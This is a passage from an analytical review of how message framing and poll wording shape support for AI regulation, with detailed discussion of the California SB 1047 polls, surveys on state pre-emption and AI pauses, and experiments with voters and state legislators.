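Brodeur and colleagues also told half the readers of each message that its figures came from a scientist, and the other half that they came from a news article. Across all the questions in the survey, the source made a reliable difference only when people chose between a traditional fridge and one with AI. The critical message raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when the source was a scientist, and the favourable one lowered it by 6.0 points when the source was a news article, but support for regulation did not differ reliably between the two sources.

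The subsidy question shows that a message's effect depends heavily on whether it bears on the policy. People who had read that AI saves energy in buildings were much keener to subsidise AI for heating and cooling buildings, which the message had given them a reason to support. The same message gave them no particular reason to oppose environmental rules for AI companies, and it may even have given them a reason to favour regulation, because it attributed part of the savings to energy efficiency policies.

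The two groups read different facts, so this experiment tests emphasis frames rather than loaded words. Whether readers of the critical message were right to want stricter rules depends on how realistic a scenario with AI in every search is.

### Whole articles

An experiment in May 2024 with about 3,000 Americans used longer texts. Some participants read an invented news article of roughly 400 words on the benefits of AI for health care, work, public safety and education. Others read an equally long article on the harm AI might do in the same areas, such as pupils never learning to write properly and spending more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

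The critical article made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative on a 7-point scale, and the favourable one made them 0.40 points more positive. People who read the critical article also rated federal regulation of AI as 0.21 points more important (p = 0.008). The favourable article did not significantly reduce this rating, although the researchers had expected it to. Readers of the critical article agreed 0.31 points more strongly that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing further AI applications.

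The unequal group sizes are a reason for caution. The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the researchers originally assigned equal numbers to each group, they lost more than a third of the people assigned an article. Those who remained may already have differed from the control group, perhaps by being more patient, more interested in AI or more worried about it.

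The published effects on support for developing AI are identical to those on whether people think its benefits outweigh its risks, at 0.24 points for the favourable article and −0.67 for the critical one. This could be a coincidence, but a copying mistake seems more likely. The figures for regulation don't share this problem.

Expressed as a percentage of each scale, the results of the two experiments that asked about regulation are quite consistent:

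| Experiment | Text | Change in beliefs about AI | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Critical message | −15% | +2.7% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Favourable message | +10% | −2.1%, possibly by chance |
| May 2024 | Critical article | −13% | +3.5% |
| May 2024 | Favourable article | +7% | No clear change |

In both surveys, views of AI changed several times as much as views of regulation, though the beliefs measured were somewhat different. Brodeur and colleagues asked about the environment, while the other survey covered jobs, health care and other areas.

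One possible reason is that support for regulation was already high, which left less room for it to grow. In Brodeur's control group it averaged 42 on the scale from −100 to 100. This can't be the whole explanation, because support had plenty of room to fall and the favourable texts hardly lowered it. More probably, people think useful technologies can need regulation too, as cars and medicines do. Someone who has just read about AI's benefits for patients can still want it tested.

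The texts were also mainly about what AI does, so readers had to work out for themselves what this implied for the law. Neither experiment tested a claim about a rule itself, for example that it would delay medical tools or drive companies abroad.

### Ranking the messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 messages about the risks of AI, three on each of six themes. They want the public to demand stricter rules for AI and were looking for the best way to achieve this.

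In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This format kept them from scoring every message highly, as people tend to do when they rate messages one at a time. Messages about jobs came first, followed closely by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, came last overall and ranked in the bottom two for most groups of respondents.

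Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They attribute the failure of messages about existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about their own death, but the survey didn't test that explanation. The messages could also have failed because people found them hard to believe, or because the risk seemed too remote for a petition to influence.

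Without a control group, a ranking only measures how messages compare with each other. The lowest-ranked message might still have a strong effect, or the highest-ranked might have none. The articles about catastrophic dangers that Hou and colleagues used did shift opinions. That is consistent with the ranking, because a text can change minds even if readers would have found another one more compelling. People may also be poor judges of what would get them to act. In the focus groups that accompanied the survey, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and they thought it was up to them to retrain.

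The wording of individual messages also mattered. The mental health theme did badly mostly because of one message, in which someone recalls that AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average score was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Each theme had only three messages, so one awkward sentence can make the whole theme look unpersuasive.

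### Do people prefer safety, or the word "safety"?

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment uses the loaded word to describe the purpose of a rule, not the technology, which makes the experiment more relevant to political argument than most of the others. It is also much larger. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals, three about AI at work, three about policing and three about warfare.

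Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when its purpose was safety rather than innovation. This gap was roughly four times as large as their preference for governments over technology firms, or their preference for international over national rules. It was largest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China (p = 0.072).

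In the same survey, people chose the first proposal on the screen 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%, a difference of nearly 12 points, so a proposal's position mattered about as much as its purpose. Because the features were random, this effect did not bias the comparison between safety and innovation, but it suggests that many people did not weigh each choice very carefully.

The two labels are not perfectly matched. "People's safety against AI harms" mentions people and harms, while "technological innovation in AI" mentions no one who would benefit. "People's prosperity through AI innovation" would have been a fairer match. The balanced summary that respondents read first probably offset some of the difference.

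Several findings suggest that the answers reflect a real preference. The gap was wider among people who considered AI risky or unpredictable and among those who expected it to affect them badly. It was also slightly wider among people who had passed a demanding attention check, so it didn't come from respondents who clicked on a pleasant word without reading further. The gap was the same size in the first and last sets of proposals, whereas the preference for government over companies grew by 3 to 4 points after the first set.

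These findings are also compatible with an effect of the word "safety". "Freedom" raised support for a controversial speech mostly in countries where people care about being free, and "safety" may likewise have its strongest effect on people who are already worried.

Respondents' preference for safety barely changed across AI at work, in policing and in warfare, though a scheduling program and an autonomous weapon pose very different dangers. They evidently noticed what the proposals were about, because they preferred governments to technology firms for rules on policing and warfare but showed no clear preference for rules on work. The steady preference for safety could mean that everyone likes the word, or that respondents sincerely believe safety comes first everywhere.

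Lundgren and Tallberg had the survey translated professionally, but the usual words in German (*Sicherheit*) and Chinese (*anquan*) each cover both safety and security. A German respondent thinking about AI in warfare could have had national security in mind. Differences between countries may therefore come partly from the words available in each language.

An experiment could separate a preference for safety rules from the effect of the word "safety" by varying the label and the content independently. Half of the respondents might read that companies must test large AI models before release to strengthen "safety", and the other half that the tests are meant to strengthen "innovation", on the theory that customers buy products they trust. A second measure, such as public funding for AI start-ups, would also appear under both labels. If people chose the testing rule equally often under either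 label, the 12-point gap would reflect a preference for the kind of rule that "safety" brings to mind. If both measures drew more support when labelled "safety", much of the gap would come from the word.

Until someone does this, the result is good evidence that people like the idea of regulation that protects them. Lundgren and Tallberg go further and argue that American policy, which emphasizes innovation, is out of step with the public. That may be true, but when respondents rated proposals one by one, those to promote innovation also scored above the midpoint of the 7-point scale, on average. Most people seem to want both protection and innovation, which a forced choice between them cannot show.

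### "Freedom" and "totalitarian"

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read an AI proposal described as "totalitarian", as an attack on "freedom", or in similar terms, and then measured their support for it. The closest is a pair of messages in the FrameWorks Institute's third survey. Both included a complaint that companies use people's data without their knowledge or consent. One followed this with a call for "guaranteed rights" over personal data, and the other with a call for government to protect those rights. Comparing the two could have shown whether people like a rule less when they notice that the government will enforce it, but the institute has not published results for either message.

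What is known about the effect of these words on AI policy is therefore an inference from other subjects, such as the experiments in which calling a policy "socialist" hardly changed support for it. A direct test would not be difficult to design. Everyone would read the same description of a rule, including who enforces it, whom it covers and what the penalties are. The groups would differ only in what an opponent says about it:

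- The first group reads no criticism.
- The second reads that opponents call the rule totalitarian.
- The third reads that opponents expect the government to keep its new powers permanently and use them for other purposes.

The difference between the first two groups would measure the total effect of the accusation. The third group hears the main claim behind the accusation without the word "totalitarian". If the second group turned against the rule more than the third, the word would have an effect beyond that of the claim alone. Researchers would also need to ask participants what they now believe about the rule, since "totalitarian" might suggest secret police or mass surveillance, which the third version doesn't mention.

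Such an experiment would have to be large. If 70% of people support the rule when they read no criticism, and the word "totalitarian" reduces this to 67%, researchers would need about 3,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Brodeur and colleagues had about 430 in each group, which was enough for the effects they were looking for but far too few for this one. An experiment of that size that found no effect could not rule out the possibility that the word lowers support by several points.

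The choice of rule would also matter. Applying the word "totalitarian" to both a testing rule and a register of AI chips would show whether it lowers support for any proposal or only for those it describes more closely.

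## How poll wording changes measured support for AI regulation

Unlike most of the experiments on AI, opinion polls often ask about a particular rule. In the summer of 2024, pollsters asked Californians about the same AI safety bill in very different words. One poll found voters against it by 18 points, and another found them in favour by 39. National polls on AI since then have also produced conflicting headlines, especially about whether states should make their own laws.

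The Californian bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans aimed at preventing mass casualties or similar disasters. According to The American Prospect, it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training, which was above the estimated cost of any known model. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, but only if the developer had ignored its plan or written one that fell short of industry best practice.

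### Three polls on one bill

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, used a poll by the firm Bold Decision in which likely voters opposed the bill by 46% to 28% (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). A month earlier, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, had found 59% in favour and 20% against (Future of Life Institute, *SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). After critics questioned the earlier polling, the AI Policy Institute wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. It published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

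| Poll (2024) | Sample | Support | Oppose | Neither | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | 1,000 | 59% | 20% | 22% | +39 |
| Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | 1,005 | 28% | 46% | 26% | −18 |
| AI Policy Institute and Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 | 62% | 25% | 13% | +37 |

Sampling error could explain perhaps 10 points of the 57-point gap between the first two polls. A sudden shift in public opinion probably doesn't explain the rest, because the AI Policy Institute also found 65% support in early August, around the time of the Chamber's poll.

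### What the questions told people

Hardly any respondents would have read the bill, so most were judging each poll's description of it, and the three descriptions have little in common.

| | Chamber of Commerce | AI Policy Institute, July | Institute and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Creates an agency to "determine how AI models can be developed" | Requires safety tests | Requires safety protocols, audits and certification, and creates a state board |
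| Who has to comply | "small startup companies" | Companies that develop advanced AI | Developers of large AI models |
| What happens to violators | Fines of "tens of millions of dollars" | Liability for catastrophic harm if they failed to take precautions | Lawsuits by the attorney general |
| Case for the bill | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | The same |
| Case against the bill | Companies, investment and jobs would leave | It would harm innovation, create red tape and drive companies away | It would concentrate power and harm open-source AI |

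The Chamber's question has the most obvious loaded words. It described startups having to obey "orders from state bureaucrats" and called the bill an example of "burdensome regulations". "Requirements set by state officials" would have described the same thing with less contempt. The July question also included loaded words from opponents, who accused supporters of "fear mongering" and said the bill would "needlessly create red tape", but most respondents still supported the bill. That question attributed the words to opponents and included supporters' arguments, whereas the Chamber's used "bureaucrats" in its own description of the law. The September question used the bill's full name, which contains "Safe", "Secure" and "Innovation".

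Each question also included only some of the facts about the bill. The Chamber's question mentioned fines but not the conduct that would lead to them, and it left out the safety plans that were the bill's purpose. The first question in the July poll did not mention a new regulator. A later question in that poll described a "Frontier Model Division" that would oversee compliance, and 53% supported it, compared with 74% for requiring safety measures. Only 13% opposed the division, so the idea of a new agency was not unpopular in itself.

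The phrase "small startup companies" is misleading regardless of tone. A company that can spend $100 million training one model is not small. The bill also capped its largest penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used for training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. Only a developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that computing, or had broken the law before, could face a fine of tens of millions.

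The Chamber's respondents heard no argument for the bill. Those in the other two polls heard both sides, but the arguments weren't equally strong. In July the opponents' case included an insult, which Chong and Druckman's research suggests is a weak argument. In September the opponents' case was about open-source AI, which matters a great deal to people like Ball but probably matters less to most voters than jobs do. The July question also ended with the opponents' argument, while the September question ended with the supporters'.

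Earlier questions in the Chamber's poll may also have affected answers about SB 1047. Just before asking about the bill, the Chamber told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had about 18 million jobs at the time. The Chamber then asked how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry. Someone who had just answered "very important" would have found it awkward to support a law they thought would drive the industry away.

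Finally, the Chamber's poll offered "neutral" as an answer, while the July poll offered "not sure". A person who understands the bill and sees merit on both sides could accurately answer "neutral", but answering "not sure" would wrongly suggest that they were confused.

### Was it a push question?

A push question is one worded to produce a particular answer. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the Chamber's question was a push question, and that it was surprising opposition had reached only 46%. Wiener called it a "push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

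A push poll is a campaign tactic in which callers pretend to be pollsters to spread damaging claims to many voters, with no interest in their answers. The Chamber's survey had a normal sample and recorded what people said, so "push question" is the better description. Campaigns use such questions legitimately to find out which arguments work. A fair summary of this result would have been that 46% of likely voters opposed the bill after hearing the case against it.

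Rosenblatt's summary of the result was that voters opposed the bill "when presented information" about it, but Rosenblatt did not mention that all of the information was hostile. Politico then reported the result in its California newsletter before the Chamber had published the full question.

Denise Davis defended the question for the Chamber, saying that it came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the text about financial penalties. That defence holds for the mention of large fines, but not for "small startup companies", or for "bureaucrats" and "burdensome", which are the Chamber's own judgments.

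The AI Policy Institute defends its September poll as balanced, and can point out that Ball, an opponent of the bill, helped to write it. Ball's involvement helped guard against wording that favoured the bill. It does not make the wording neutral, because two experts may agree on a question that covers the issues they argue about but leaves out what would sway everybody else.

### Why the gap cannot be divided

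The polls can't show how many of the 57 points came from the word "bureaucrats" and how many from the false impression about startups, because the loaded words, facts, arguments, earlier questions, answer options and samples all changed together.

The answer options cannot explain most of the gap. Even if the 26% of respondents who were neutral in the Chamber's poll had all supported the bill, it would have led by only 54% to 46%. The joint poll also suggests that critical language has a moderate effect when people hear both sides. In later questions with fuller arguments, support led by 26 points after one set of arguments and by 15 after another, in which critics warned of "stifling innovation through burdensome regulations". The last question also named famous people on each side, including Elon Musk in favour and Nancy Pelosi against, so the fall in the lead from 37 to 15 points was not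 all due to wording.

Even with a perfect list of the differences, nobody could say how much each one contributed, because their effects may depend on one another. A claim about small startups is more damaging when nobody corrects it, and "bureaucrats" may sound worse when they are fining a small company. An experiment that switched five of these differences on and off independently would need 32 versions of the question. It could measure the effect of each difference and of the main combinations, but nobody has run one on SB 1047.

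The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could each cite a poll in their favour, and there is no sign that either poll determined his decision.

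### Safety against innovation

National pollsters often ask people to choose between safety and innovation. The polling firm Change Research did so in *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), and *Trump and AI* (2026) reduced the choice to two words. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about one policy and mentioned its cost in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media mentioned "kids and teens" in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025).

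| Poll | Safety option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025, 2,299 voters | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increases risk | 62% to 20% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | "Safety" | "Innovation" | 76% to 12% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026, 1,202 adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Oppose this | 86% to 9% |
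| Common Sense Media, May 2025, 1,022 voters | Protect children and teenagers from dangers online | Generally avoid regulation, in pursuit of growth and innovation | 86% to 7% |

Respondents favored safety by a wide margin in every poll. The margin was smallest in the Change Research poll, the only one that stated a downside to both options, but that poll was also the oldest, and concern about AI has grown since. The wording of the Common Sense Media question made its result almost inevitable, because few people will say that economic growth matters more to them than protecting children.

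None of the questions specifies how much slower development would be, or who would pay for it. Many Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so to them "even if it slows down AI development" describes a benefit rather than a serious concession. A question about paying $20 more a month, or waiting two more years for a medical tool, would test their commitment better. People who choose "safety" may also have different dangers in mind.

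A forced choice hides how much people value the option they reject, as in the seven-country conjoint experiment. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) avoided this by having 2,140 adults rate the government's possible goals one at a time. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. In the two-word question about a week earlier, only 12% had chosen innovation over safety. Both figures can be accurate, since a person may care about innovation and still put it second. A politician who quoted only the 12% would misrepresent what voters want.

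Mentioning a drawback can reduce support considerably. The AI governance non-profit Fathom surveyed 2,036 Americans in early 2026. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control. Adding this condition changes the proposal as well as the wording. Cooperation might mean sharing test results, which takes very little authority from a government, or accepting foreign inspectors, which takes more.

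### Falling behind China

Opponents of strict rules usually warn that the rules would let China overtake the United States. Polls that mention China produce closer results, though not always.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even when told that this might cede the lead in AI to China. With that wording, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though by a narrower margin than Democrats. In the firm's March 2025 survey, 65% called preserving America's lead over China a worthwhile goal. Most voters evidently want both safety and a lead over China, but lean towards safety when they have to choose.

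Napolitan News Service (2026) found a much closer split among 1,000 registered voters in March 2026. It asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or adopting "strict government regulations" that could hand the lead to China or another country. Of those surveyed, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation, and 23% were not sure. Voters were predicting which danger was greater, not choosing a policy. The wording named China as a country that could benefit from strict regulation but described no specific harm from limited regulation, which may be why fewer people chose limited regulation as the greater risk than chose safety rules in other polls.

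A third kind of wording makes the careful option sound patriotic. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between "taking a careful, controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI. The careful option meant not releasing tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose it, according to *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a digest by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants strict regulation. Both options appeal to concern about foreign rivals, so the question doesn't make respondents choose between safety and national security.

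The prospect of losing the AI lead to China probably matters to many people. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. When AP-NORC asked about goals separately that month, slightly under half of adults rated competing with China as highly important, well below the shares for human control and protecting workers. Competition with China may matter more to people when a question presents falling behind as a possible consequence of safer policy than when they rate goals separately.

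### A ban on state laws, or a cure for a patchwork

Polls on federal pre-emption of state AI laws have produced the most contradictory headlines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In November, supporters tried to add a similar measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Within a few days, one poll suggested that three-quarters of voters agreed with them, and another suggested that most disagreed.

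The first came from TechNet, an association of technology executives, which reported the figures in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). The second came from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, in its *National AI Toplines* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also asked about the defence bill that month, in its *Poll*.

| Poll (November 2025) | Choice offered | For a national rule or block | For state laws |
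|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, 1,978 voters | "A single national development policy", or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71%, later 75% | 29%, later 25% |
| Demand Progress, 2,257 likely voters | States should not, or should, be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% |
| Demand Progress, 1,529 of the same voters | A single standard that states may not add to, or a federal minimum that they may | 34% | 53% |
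| Institute for Family Studies | Support or oppose blocking states from regulating AI, through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% |

TechNet's question offered a choice between a "single" national policy and 50 separate state ones, with no "not sure" option. It left out a position that many people hold, which is a federal minimum with room for stricter state laws. That was the most popular choice in the Demand Progress poll, and in May, 73% of voters in the Common Sense Media poll had wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. People with this view had to choose one of TechNet's two options, and might well have picked the national policy as the closer one.

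The wording of TechNet's options also favours one side. "Mandating" sounds harsher than "making", and "50 individual states" suggests 50 conflicting rulebooks, though many states would probably pass similar laws or none. Before the first version of the question, respondents had heard about China winning the AI race and about the need for a national standard to keep America competitive.

TechNet then gave respondents a long list of statements, nearly all in favour of national rules, and asked again. Respondents heard that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year (most bills never become law), and that a "fragmented system" might help China. Support for a single policy rose from 71% to 75%. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) did much the same in June, and support rose from 71% to 76%. These are small increases for so much one-sided material. There was no comparison group,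 and people may have wanted to be consistent with their first answer, but TechNet seems to have gained much more support from its choice of options than from its arguments.

TechNet's summary of the June poll uses the word "patchwork" several times, but the poll questions do not use it. The summary describes respondents who worried about a "fragmented system" as voters worried about a "fragmented patchwork". TechNet (2025) made a more serious change to a November finding. In that poll, 68% agreed that state and local authorities "should not set national security standards" for AI, but the press release omitted the word "national". Someone who thinks Montana should leave national security to Washington may still want the state to require secure chatbots.

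Opponents of pre-emption also used favourable wording. Common Sense Media found that 81% of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The statement began by calling AI exciting but risky, and the poll offered no opposing statement. When the same poll asked more directly about the ten-year provision in the budget bill, 59% opposed it. The press release called the provision a "reckless ban on AI safety laws", which treats every state AI law as a safety law.

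The Institute for Family Studies' question also combined two issues. Voters could answer "oppose" because they disliked pre-emption or because they disliked adding unrelated measures to a military spending bill. The one-line question in YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025) did not mention the military. If the published shares follow YouGov's usual order of answers, 34% of the 14,928 adults surveyed on 26 November supported blocking state laws, 36% opposed it and 30% were not sure. Mentioning the military bill may therefore have turned some people against the proposal, although the results may also differ because the institute surveyed voters and YouGov surveyed all adults.

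Party labels also seem to matter. In the Demand Progress poll, Republicans favoured letting states make their own laws by 47% to 41%. A later question described pre-emption as a Republican policy that Democrats wanted to keep out of the military bill, and gave each party's argument. Republicans then sided with their party by 44% to 32%. Party loyalty probably explains some of this reversal, but the arguments may also have contributed.

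Two later polls help to reconcile the results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. The federal government was chosen by 52% and state governments by 15%, while 33% were not sure. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters a middle option. Half would let states act until Congress passed federal rules, 20% would let states make rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI. Americans can therefore want the federal government to lead and still object to blocking state laws before it has acted. Congress had not passed a national standard when Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, a gap that CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* criticised.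 At that time, "a single national policy" and "blocking state laws" described the same step, but the first phrase implied a national policy that did not yet exist.

### Pausing, slowing and stopping

Pollsters began asking about a pause after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Within weeks, YouGov found 69% of American adults in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% against. That spring, the research group Rethink Priorities asked a different question and found 51% for and 25% against. According to Public Citizen, an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. Support already varied by about 20 points depending on the question and the pollster, though these figures are mainly of historical interest because few people had used a chatbot for more than a few months.

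Later polls asked about more demanding proposals. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute found 64% in favour of an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Such a pause could last for decades, because nobody has agreed what would count as proof, so it is a much stronger measure than a six-month pause. The phrase "proven to be safe" also makes the pause easier to support, since it is hard to argue for releasing AI that hasn't been proven safe.

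Two polls from September 2026 give a clearer comparison. Hendrix (2026) printed their questions alongside three others in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

| Answer | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 30% | 12% |
| Slow down | 47% | 43% |
| Keep the current pace | 14% | 37% |
| Speed up | 5% | 7% |

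Quinnipiac's first option was that companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The CBS version was "Stop development". Quinnipiac gave a reason for stopping, limited the stop to powerful systems and implied that it would end. These additions describe a different policy, so a person could consistently choose "stop" in one poll and reject it in the other. Quinnipiac also attached the safety condition to slowing down, but not to keeping the current pace, so anyone who wanted safety evaluated had a reason to avoid the third answer. Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, while YouGov's respondents answered online, which may also account for part of the difference in results.

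The other three polls in Hendrix's comparison asked whether AI was moving too fast, and between 59% and 71% of respondents said it was. People can think so without supporting a law, and some may hope that companies will slow down by themselves.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey offered a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, only 21% chose the ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban. The same survey asked about banning a local data centre, with identical wording for the ban each time. Support was 57% when the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was a centre with mandatory safeguards. A campaigner could truthfully quote any of these figures as the share who would choose a ban, but readers could not interpret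 the figure without knowing the alternative.

### Does the wording ever change the overall direction?

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent probability-sample surveys of Americans' views on AI, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the wording clearly affected the shares. Pew offered a middle answer, essentially equally concerned and excited, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good.

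Roser left out online panels that anyone can join, because their results can be badly biased. Some of those panels give more favorable results. The Fathom survey found 40% excited, 23% concerned and 35% both. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found 44% optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic. The type of sample may explain this, since people who join online panels presumably like technology more than most, but the wording may explain it too. "Optimistic about the future" directs attention to what AI could become, while "more harm than good in your day-to-day life" directs it to what AI is doing now. Not all online panels give favorable results, however. The AI Policy Institute's found 56% more concerned than excited and 18% more excited than concerned.

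Roser's comparison is about AI itself, but people can like a technology and still want it regulated, or dislike it and distrust the regulators. The evidence on regulation in general is, if anything, more one-sided. In early 2026, Annenberg asked its probability-based panel (described in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% said too little, 8% too much and 26% about right. Even among the 84 respondents who felt very positive about AI, 43% said too little and 4% too much. Most voters also wanted new regulations in a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), as did nearly two-thirds in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

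The AI Policy Institute tried to show that this support persists however the question is worded. It tested eight versions of a question about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The range is informative, but the institute, which wants more regulation, wrote all eight versions. Voters who heard only that "state bureaucrats" would fine small companies turned against SB 1047, so a determined opponent can probably still persuade most people with an opinion to reject a particular bill. Support for regulation in general is harder to reverse than support for any one rule, but it gives little guidance about licences, pauses or pre-emption.

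In the Demand Progress poll, 61% of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate business in general too much, and 25% that it would regulate too little. When asked about AI, 62% worried more about too little regulation, and 24% about too much. Attacks on AI rules as red tape may therefore have limited force, because words like "bureaucrats" and "burdensome" appeal to a worry about overregulation that many of these voters don't apply to AI.

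## How legislators and AI researchers respond to framing

Legislators and AI researchers might be harder to sway with loaded words than voters are, because someone who already knows what a rule does has less need to guess from a word like "safeguard" or "chokehold". But in the experiments on free speech and government spending, education only sometimes made people less susceptible to framing.

Legislators and AI researchers also know different things, and each may be ignorant of what the other knows. A legislator who hears that a testing rule is a "chokehold" can check whether the bill lets an agency refuse a release and how long the agency has to decide. An AI researcher may never have read a bill, but can judge whether the test would catch anything and how many weeks it would take. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports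 critics' complaint that politicians who don't use AI can't grasp how fast it is changing.

### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

The best experiment on legislators and AI took place in late 2021. Working with a non-partisan think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators to invite them to a December webinar about AI. Each legislator received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random.

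Some versions of the email to legislators told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered more neutral expert information, with fact sheets. The emails also emphasized either the economic and geopolitical side of AI or its social and ethical side. Legislators in the control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

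The researchers recorded whether each legislator clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised this engagement by about 30% compared with the control email, and expert information worked about as well. Both Democrats and Republicans engaged as much with the economic emails as with the ethical ones. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because so much official discussion treats AI as a tool of innovation. It also contrasts with Schiff's analysis of tweets, in which Congress seemed more interested in innovation than in ethics. The randomised emails are better evidence of cause and effect, though they went to different legislators and measured a different kind of response.

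The 30% is a relative increase over the control group's engagement rate. It could mean a rise from 10% to 13%, for example, or from 2% to 2.6%.

Clicks and registrations measure attention rather than judgment. A legislator might open the story about the arrest because they want to ban facial recognition, they think the critics exaggerate, or a constituent has asked about it. In many offices, an aide probably opened the email. Schiff and Schiff write that stories were "at least as persuasive as expert information", but they did not ask anyone to judge a bill, so "at least as interesting" would be more accurate.

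The control email also limits what the experiment can show about wording. It was about an organisation, while the others were about AI, so part of the 30% may be because the AI emails were more relevant. The stories and the fact sheets also contained different information. A test of emotive wording would have needed two emails about the same arrest, one calling it "an outrage" and the other "an error".

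Attention still matters, because a legislator who never opens the email won't sponsor the bill. Engagement was much higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and also higher in states that had not yet passed an AI law. The second finding suggests that both stories and facts reach legislators when few of them have a position to defend.

### When AI bills split the parties

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, follows up the experiment with a survey of state legislators and a study of the debates on several AI laws. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and heard back from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so percentages for that party are rough.

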